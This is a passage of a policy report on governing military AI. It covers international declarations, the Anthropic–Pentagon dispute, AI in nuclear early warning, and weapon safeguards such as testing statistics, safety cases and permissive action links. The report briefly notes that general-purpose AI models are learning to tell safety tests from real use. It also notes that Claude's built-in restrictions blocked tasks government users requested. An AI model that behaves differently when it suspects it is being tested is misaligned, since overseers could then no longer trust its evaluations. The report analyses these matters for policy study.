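The United States tried to spread its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it presented in February 2023 and relaunched with other countries that November. The final text has ten measures. Endorsing states say they will review the legality of new weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, train personnel to guard against automation bias, and test systems throughout their use. They also promise safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. Several measures closely follow Directive 3000.09. The first draft included a pledge on nuclear weapons, but the final text does not.

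By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies and partners. China and Russia had not. The endorsers have held meetings and formed working groups, but no state has to report what it has done.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) had a wider membership at first. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, which brings together governments, companies and researchers. Each summit ends with a non-binding text.

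| Text | Date | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

China endorsed the Hague text, which was mostly a general call for responsible use and further discussion. The Seoul text was more specific, with passages on human control and risk assessment. The A Coruña text has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, and exchanges of information about national oversight where security allows. Support fell as the texts became more specific about what armies should do.

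By the third summit, neither of the two leading military AI powers would endorse the result. The American refusal means that the United States no longer wanted to promise these practices to others in this form. The Pentagon may not have dropped the practices themselves, since several of them are in its own directive.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

By early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. In January Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days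 to accept such a term. Amodei refused on 26 February, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

The two sides disagreed less about autonomous weapons than about who should decide on their use. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But the Pentagon would not accept a contract that gave a supplier a say in that decision.

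On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

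Anthropic sued in two courts and got different outcomes because the cases concern different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August, calling the government's record "slim". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference. The law in the California case applies only to suppliers with a bad motive, and Lin found no such motive. The appeals judges did not dispute that finding, but they read a 2018 procurement law as covering any supplier whose product creates a risk, whatever its intentions.

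Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision has become public, and the exclusion stands for now.

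### Whether a supplier's terms can act as a safeguard

Besides writing limits into a contract, a supplier can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and such a limit works even in secret operations that the company never sees. The government's own evidence supports this. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the appeals court found that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A company also knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do, and it can act without waiting for 128 states to agree in Geneva.

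The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". If a ship's crew has 90 seconds to stop a missile, a refusal could kill them. The department's doubts grew after a disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to such uncertainty. Unlike a company, an elected government also answers to voters and courts for its wars.

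Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, answered part of this argument. She thought Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a US company openly building in safety restrictions was a different matter. Open limits are easier to manage because engineers who know before deployment that a model will refuse a task can test for the refusal and give the task to another system. The danger comes from limits that are unclear or that a supplier might reinterpret during an operation.

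Even a well-tested limit binds only the customers of the company that sets it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published a clause under which its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause adds little to the government's own rules, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

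Anthropic's limits also covered less than the publicity suggested. A ban on autonomous warfare does not prevent a model from ranking hundreds of targets for people to approve, as Claude reportedly did in the war with Iran. That use has raised the most immediate questions about whether humans are in control only in name.

Trump's June memorandum makes it harder for any American supplier to limit how the military uses its AI. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year, and must bring in models from several suppliers. A supplier's terms can therefore delay a use and start a public argument about it, but they are a poor substitute for a rule that binds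 the military. The memorandum might still allow a limit that the supplier and the government have agreed and tested in advance.

### What the voluntary rules have changed

National rules and declarations have had their clearest effect on procedure. An American developer of a drone like the one in the valley has to produce a test plan, a legal review and evidence that operators understand the controls. The CSIS article calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Britain has named officials who answer for AI in defence. The Political Declaration gave dozens of governments without such a policy a list to copy, although some might have written similar rules anyway.

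Evidence that any of these rules changed a weapon is much harder to find. The Pentagon does not publish how many systems it has reviewed, rejected or exempted by waiver. It revised the targeting doctrine without announcing the change, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. The June memorandum is to have a classified annex. China and Russia publish even less about their approvals. Outsiders cannot tell whether a rule stopped a dangerous weapon, improved it, or just added paperwork to a decision officials had already made.

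Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year without revealing what any weapon does. If waivers rose sharply during a war, other governments would learn that the directive restrains the Pentagon less in wartime. The figures would still omit exempt defensive systems, including those on drone boats that may meet Chinese vessels.

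## Human control over nuclear weapons decisions

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. These promises, like the declarations on conventional weapons, have no legal force between states. They also cover only the launch decision, which comes late in a long process. Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, computers and communication links that a government uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. AI can affect every part of this system even if a person decides whether to launch.

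### Where AI can enter the process

If Russia fired missiles at the United States, American satellites would detect the heat of the engines almost at once, and radars would pick up the missiles some minutes later. Software would combine the readings into an estimate of how many missiles were coming and where they would land. Officers would judge whether the attack was real, and advisers would present options to the president. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. After the checks and the briefing, the president might have only a few minutes to decide.

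| Stage | What AI could do | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Tell a missile's exhaust from sunlight, a fire or a space launch | It reports an attack that is not happening, or misses a real one |
| Sensor fusion | Combine satellite, radar and other data into one estimate | One bad reading distorts the estimate, and officers no longer see that the sensors disagree |
| Decision support | Predict the enemy's next move and draft options | The list leaves out the option of waiting |
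| Communications | Route orders around damaged links and detect intruders | It delays a genuine order, or the news that an alarm was false |
| Delivery systems | Steer an aircraft or underwater drone past defences | The craft strays, or misses an order to return |

A promise to keep the launch decision in human hands does not restrict AI at any of the five stages. If software wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and the president picks a retaliatory strike from a list that another program drafted, the government has started a nuclear war by mistake without breaking its promise, because a human made the decision. Researchers have studied decision support the most, through the simulated nuclear crises in which language models gave unstable advice, but an error in early warning may be harder to catch because everyone later in the process relies on the same data.

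Early warning systems have already relied on computers for decades. AI could improve them by recognising harmless events faster, which would give leaders more time. But engineers train such software on examples, and nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so they have to use test launches and simulations. The software may behave unpredictably in situations that neither covered.

People may also have little control over a nuclear delivery system after they order its launch. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so Poseidon would have to navigate by itself for long periods and would be hard to stop.

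### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow received a signal that an American missile was on its way, followed by signals of four more. Relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm.

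Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

The Petrov case is good evidence that a person can catch an error using knowledge the machine lacks. The software assessed flashes of light, while Petrov considered whether a war would begin this way. The case is weaker evidence for the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors could have waited to see whether radar confirmed the alarm. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm would have led to a launch. The story became public only in the 1990s, and many details depend on Petrov's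 memory.

The Petrov case also does not prove that people are generally better judges than machines. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Petrov himself had a reason to doubt the alarm that he would not have had with a more reliable system. An officer whose software had worked perfectly for twenty years would find it much harder to reject an alarm.

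### How likely an alarm is to be real

That officer could be wrong to trust the alarm even if the software were excellent, because real attacks are so rare. Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm every 1,000 days.

Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the system would on average face one attack and almost certainly detect it. It would also raise about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real about once in 101 times. In symbols:

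P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption changed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms occur once in 10,000 days | 9% |
| In a crisis, the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
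| A second, independent sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm | 91% |

Detecting real attacks more reliably barely increases how far an alarm can be trusted. Reducing false alarms helps more, but even in a system with one false alarm in 27 years, about ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Adding a second sensor that fails for different reasons helps by far the most. Sunlight on clouds can fool a satellite but not a radar, so US practice is to look for confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor.

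Checking satellite data against radar data helps guard against false alarms, but AI could weaken this protection without anyone noticing. If one program interprets both sets of data, a flaw in that program can produce two alarms that look independent. An officer then believes the chance of a real attack is 91% when it may be close to 1%.

The crisis figure is the most worrying. An alarm that officers should almost certainly dismiss in a quiet year is as likely to be real as false when they already expect an attack. Officers have to judge how likely an attack is, and that judgement could rest on the output of another program.

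### Russia's Perimeter system

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", is the usual example of a machine that could start a nuclear strike. The Soviet Union brought it into service in the mid-1980s so that the country could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few former Soviet officers and from writers who interviewed them, chiefly Bruce Blair, an American nuclear expert, and David Hoffman, in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

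In the best-supported account, the leadership first has to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system then checks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it finds both, authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker, who can launch special rockets that broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, insisted that people remained part of this chain. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

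Other accounts describe Perimeter as able to operate without any human involvement. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was in service, but he did not explain how much of it was automatic. There is no good public evidence that it uses modern AI. It does show that a government afraid of losing its leaders may delegate part of a nuclear decision in advance, and that the technology for this has existed for forty years.

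Some Americans have supported the idea too. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists with ties to the US Air Force, argued in War on the Rocks that shrinking warning times might require an automated American response system. A promise of human control therefore rules out something that serious people have proposed.

### What the Western powers have promised

The United States, Britain and France each made commitments in 2022, and the differences in wording matter.

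- **United States.** The Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.
- **Britain.** The defence AI strategy promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever use Britain makes of AI in its strategic systems.
- **All three together.** In a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" sovereign decisions on nuclear use. This is also the clearest French commitment.

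The American and joint promises use the word "informing". A warning that missiles are coming informs the president's decision, so these promises also cover early warning and decision support. Britain's own sentence is about who holds political authority, and a prime minister could hold that authority while relying on a faulty alarm.

Even the wider wording allows merely nominal control, because it does not require anyone to look at the underlying data or have a second source. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The statement also mentioned validating messages from commanders, which extends the concern to communications.

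### The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

China had not joined any of these texts, nor the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, which repeated the three Western powers' formula almost word for word. But when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point.

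The Lima wording is narrower than the Western formula because it covers the decision, not the actions that inform it. The Los Angeles Times later described it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes well beyond the text. Both governments remained free to use AI in their warning systems, which matters more as China changes its forces. According to BusinessLIVE, the Pentagon expected China to keep much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030, and missiles ready to fire on warning leave less time to discover that the warning was false.

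Still, the Lima statement was the first by the two presidents to connect AI with nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times it was "a breaking of the seal". He also said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap. That suspicion may explain why they accepted a sentence that restricted so little.

### The General Assembly resolution of 2025

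States without nuclear weapons wanted to go further, and in 2025 they brought the UN General Assembly a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The Assembly's First Committee approved it that November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December. The United States and Russia voted against it.

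The scope of the resolution probably explains the American vote better than any wish to let machines launch missiles, which Washington had promised not to allow. The resolution covered command, control and communications, which include the most secret parts of a nuclear force, and governments do not want to discuss weaknesses in these systems in front of the whole UN. They may also want to use AI there, for instance to detect intruders in their networks, and would resist a text that treats it mainly as a risk. States without nuclear weapons can fairly reply that a false alarm would endanger them too, although they have no say in the design of the warning systems.

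### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for their countries' first three-way summit. Their joint declaration, printed in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The first three concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

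No version of the declaration mentions AI or human control. All three governments published versions that differ mainly in the order of the names, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026).

Ronald Reagan used the declaration's best-known sentence in 1984 and repeated it with the Soviet Union in 1985. China, Russia and the United States later affirmed it with Britain and France in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022). The promised three-way dialogue is newer, but it has no date. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

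### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

The claim about AI came a day later, and only from the US side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that, at their separate meeting, Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he put it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, includes both statements.

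The Chinese account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own appeal, not as something the two presidents agreed, and does not connect it with weapons. Yet the same readout records an agreement on an action plan for relations between the two countries. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* reported that Xi had made the same appeal, about AI in general, at the White House in September.

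Trump's own remarks do not settle the matter. He spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told a Fox News reporter that both leaders wanted moderate regulations for safety. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the White House did not answer a request for more detail. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump also warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

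Neither government has published a joint text of the agreement. Official readouts are selective, so Beijing's silence does not prove Bessent wrong, and his account fits what Xi has said for months. But China could deny the military commitment without contradicting anything it has put in writing. The Lima statement is better established because both governments recorded it.

Bessent's versions also set different standards. If humans must be involved in any military decision that AI makes, a ship's gun set to fire automatically at incoming missiles may break the rule. If the rule covers only major actions, the gun is probably exempt. And if a human only has to be involved in launching an operation, a general could order an offensive and let autonomous drones choose every target. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has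 explained how the agreement will work. The open questions include which actions are major, how much a person has to do, and how anyone would monitor compliance.

Bessent's account would cover a nuclear strike, which is clearly a major military action, but he did not say so. He described the talks on containing the growth of nuclear weapons as a separate discussion, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). It is less clear whether his account would cover a cyberattack on a warning satellite. Such an attack kills nobody and might not seem major to the side that carries it out, but the other side could take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

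### Why critics call such promises empty

It is easy for leaders to promise that humans will control the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Few leaders want a machine that can start a war without them, and the promise does not require any country to give up a missile, open a bunker or delete software. But rivals have no obvious way to check whether a government is keeping the promise, so they may not discover a violation until it is too late.

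The record of the older nuclear pledge supports the critics. Seven weeks after the five powers affirmed in January 2022 that nuclear war must never be fought, Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the repetition in Shenzhen positive but told The Korea Times that "we need much more than rhetoric". New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the US and Russian arsenals at over 5,000 each. Beijing therefore has little reason to accept limits first.

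### How a cheap promise can still help

Governments at odds over Taiwan, chips and trade could agree on this promise because it required them to give up little. It can be useful inside each government. Suppose a Chinese contractor offers an automated system that fires missiles as soon as satellites report an attack. An officer who distrusts the system can object that the president has publicly ruled it out, which is a stronger argument than a personal doubt about software.

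The promise gives diplomats a reason to ask questions. An American official who asks how China's warning system works seems to be gathering intelligence. It is easier to ask what China means by "human control", since both presidents have used the phrase, and to offer an American answer in return. Exchanging answers would also reduce the risk that each side automates because it believes the other already has. These benefits depend on the two governments holding that conversation, and Sullivan says the incoming Trump team showed little interest in it after Lima.

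The 1985 statement mattered partly because negotiators were already at work. Two years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and allowed inspections. The statement gave both leaders a public position that the talks could build on, though it did not produce the treaty. There is less to build on in 2026, although the United States sent Russia and China detailed proposals earlier in the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

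Governments could make more specific promises about the stages before the launch decision. Each could pledge that no warning will reach its leader based on a single program's output alone, that officers can always see the satellite and radar data separately, and that separate software will interpret each kind of data. These pledges would not require a government to reveal a weakness or accept a limit on warheads. Checking them would be difficult, but a state that follows them protects itself from its own errors whether or not its rival does the same.

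It isn't clear who would negotiate rules for AI in early warning. The dialogue that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen is about nuclear risks, and their declaration leaves out AI. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng run the US–China talks on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both men mainly handle economic policy. The subject could therefore be left out of both dialogues.

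## Safeguards against catastrophic failure

A leader's promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons does not guarantee that the surrounding machines will work. Armed forces rely on other safeguards for that. Some apply before a weapon enters service, some while it operates, and some only after an accident. Each misses certain failures, so an armed force needs several that miss different ones.

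### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when a state studies or develops the weapon and also covers weapons bought abroad. China and Russia are members of the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews under its own policy since 1974.

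Lawyers reviewing a weapon check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. A rifle's design largely settles these questions, but the answer for a drone that searches for rocket launchers depends on how often its software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, and in what weather and traffic. The lawyers therefore need the engineers' test results, because without them they would partly be guessing.

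A good legal review can stop a weapon whose normal use would be unlawful, such as a drone that attacks every vehicle in a town. It is much less likely to stop a lawful weapon that malfunctions. The boat that rammed the Chinese ship might well have passed, because its intended use was legal. States also review their own weapons and need not publish the results. The Geneva expert group could not agree on when a modified weapon needs a new review, which leaves a gap for software updates.

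### What testing can prove

The July draft of the Geneva text required testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", a provision that the ICRC urged states to keep. Even excellent tests have a statistical limit. Suppose an army runs 3,000 trials of a drone, and the drone never attacks the wrong object. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record comes from:

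(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The army can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the drone fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. If the army then uses the drone 10,000 times, the trial results are still consistent with about ten wrongful attacks. The real number may be much lower, because the calculation gives an upper limit, not an estimate.

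| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Expected failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the ceiling on the failure rate to about 1 in 630 uses. No army can stage three million live trials of a weapon. Developers can run that many in a simulator, but the reliability of the result then depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real conditions.

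The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the army ran all 3,000 in a clear desert, they would prove little about a rainy town where a common water tanker looks like a launcher. Running 100 trials in each of 30 settings would reveal more such problems, but a clean record in any one setting would only put the upper limit on the failure rate there at about 3%. In a war, the enemy also disguises and changes its equipment, so conditions become less like those in the tests.

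A software update weakens the evidence further. Most of the old results still apply if engineers change only the map display, but if they retrain the part that recognises targets, its behaviour may change in ways they did not intend, and strictly speaking the count of trials goes back to zero. An army that issues a new version every two weeks and runs 200 trials on each cannot show from those trials alone that any version's failure rate is below about 1.5%.

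*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of a scientific assessment backed by over 30 countries, reports that general-purpose AI models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. More tests of the same kind do not solve this problem, because they only measure how a model behaves when it is likely to recognise a test.

### Safety cases

A developer can bring the evidence together in a safety case, which must link each hazard to a safeguard and to evidence that the safeguard works. The main benefit is that this exposes missing steps. For example, if the developer claims that a boat stops when it loses contact, a reviewer can ask whether anyone has tested this with the steering computer switched off.

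A safety case fails when its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had left many hazards unresolved. A reviewer who gains nothing from approval is some protection against this, but neither the writers nor the reviewer can assess a hazard that nobody has thought of.

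### Limits during use

People control a weapon by limiting where, for how long and how many times it can attack. These limits also contain the damage if the weapon strays or repeats an error. Other safeguards address different failures.

| Safeguard | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person authorisation | One person's panic, malice or lapse | False information that misleads both people |
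| Self-deactivation | A weapon that stays armed after its mission | An error during the mission |
| Safe state when contact is lost | A craft that nobody can supervise | A fault while the link still works |

Two-person authorisation comes from the handling of nuclear weapons, where US rules prevent anyone from being alone with a weapon. Its value for approving targets depends on the two people judging independently. Suppose each reviewer overlooks one wrong target in ten. If they work separately and their errors are unrelated, both will overlook about 1% of wrong targets. The second reviewer adds almost nothing if both trust the same software.

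The CCW already has a numerical rule for self-deactivation. Its 1996 amended protocol on mines requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disarms it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The back-up can be as simple as a battery that runs down, which needs no software. The United States, China and Russia have all joined this protocol. A similar limit for drones would give negotiators in Geneva a standard that engineers could test. About 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough to support a figure of one in 1,000.

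Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a harmless state. In a railway air brake, compressed air holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. Weapons often have no equally harmless state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a boat that cuts its engines may drift into a shipping lane.

In the South China Sea case, the boat lost its link eleven minutes before it turned. If a separate timer had cut the engines after five minutes without a link, the boat would have been drifting when the steering failed. Commanders would resist such a timer because jamming could then immobilise a whole squadron. A compromise is to lock the guns and let the boat sail home on a fixed course, which prevents an unordered shot but not a collision.

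### Logs, investigation and recall

Logs from one accident can prevent another. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. Its flight recorders showed that software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Boeing and the US regulator reminded pilots how to respond and let the model keep flying. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after similar false readings. The two accidents killed 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later.

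Drone boats that run identical software can all have the same fault, so an accident with one is a warning about the whole fleet. A recall works well against a shared fault if investigators identify it correctly. They need the logs to survive, so each boat should regularly send copies ashore and carry a recorder that floats free if the boat sinks. A navy at war may still refuse to withdraw hundreds of boats because of one accident, much as regulators hesitated to ground the 737 MAX in peacetime.

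International civil aviation rules let the countries concerned take part in investigations meant to prevent accidents, not assign blame. Rival navies have no such arrangement for uncrewed craft. After the ramming, the US Navy could find and correct the fault, but China learned nothing it could rely on.

### Two theories of accidents

Adding safeguards may not make a system safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot observe. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to pause or improvise.

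Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it had closed and reduced the emergency cooling that the reactor needed. Perrow warned that an extra safety device can make such a system more dangerous, because it adds another part that can interact with the rest.

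A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, reached more hopeful conclusions. They studied organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to their high-reliability theory, these organisations train constantly, duplicate critical checks and encourage people to report their own mistakes. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The safety record of the US submarine fleet supports this view. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy introduced strict certification of the parts that keep water out, and it has not lost a certified submarine since.

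Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected high-reliability theory to do better, but he found more support for Perrow's. In one of his cases, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for take-off instead, and pilots prepared to launch nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

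Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any long period without an accident to luck. High-reliability theory explains the submarine record better, but it depends on stable equipment, frequent practice and one organisation in charge. A navy can meet those conditions for its own drone boats if it limits software changes, but not for an encounter between its boats and China's, which neither navy can rehearse and no single organisation commands. Perrow's remedy of loosening the coupling suits that encounter better. Both navies could keep their boats further apart and build in a delay before the boats fire, although each would lose some military advantage.

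### Sharing safeguards with a rival

The United States has shared the idea of a safeguard with a rival before. In the early 1960s, American officials worried that an ally or a rogue officer might use one of the US nuclear weapons in Europe without permission. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links for these weapons, which are locks that prevent a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code controlled by higher authorities. The locks guard against theft and unauthorised use but not against a president who orders a launch because of a false alarm.

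A Soviet weapon without such a lock was also a danger to the United States. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly so that Moscow would learn of them. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though it is unclear how much the American disclosure contributed. McNaughton gave away little, because a coded lock does not make a warhead more powerful and he did not need to explain the wiring.

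Later locks were more complex. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that complex safety technology is harder to share because engineers on both sides must work closely together, which takes trust. In the 1990s the United States reportedly declined to help China with such locks because it feared revealing too much about American weapons.

Several AI safeguards resemble the early locks. The US Navy could tell China that its boats lock their guns when they lose contact, or describe what their logs record, without revealing how well their sensors work. Before disclosing a rule like the gun lock, it would have to consider whether China could exploit it. The Navy could also share a blank template for a safety case. Test results are more sensitive because they reveal where a weapon fails. Methods that make a system more reliable are the hardest to share,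 since a technique that stops a drone from mistaking buses for tanks also helps it find tanks.

Civilian AI has the same problem, but its researchers already cooperate across borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers evaluations, loss-of-control risk assessment and secure testing facilities. Methods for detecting dangerous capabilities are probably easier to share than methods for building dependable models, because competitors could use the latter in their products. The planned US–China exchange on testing models before release would be a modest start.

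### Red lines for the most dangerous systems

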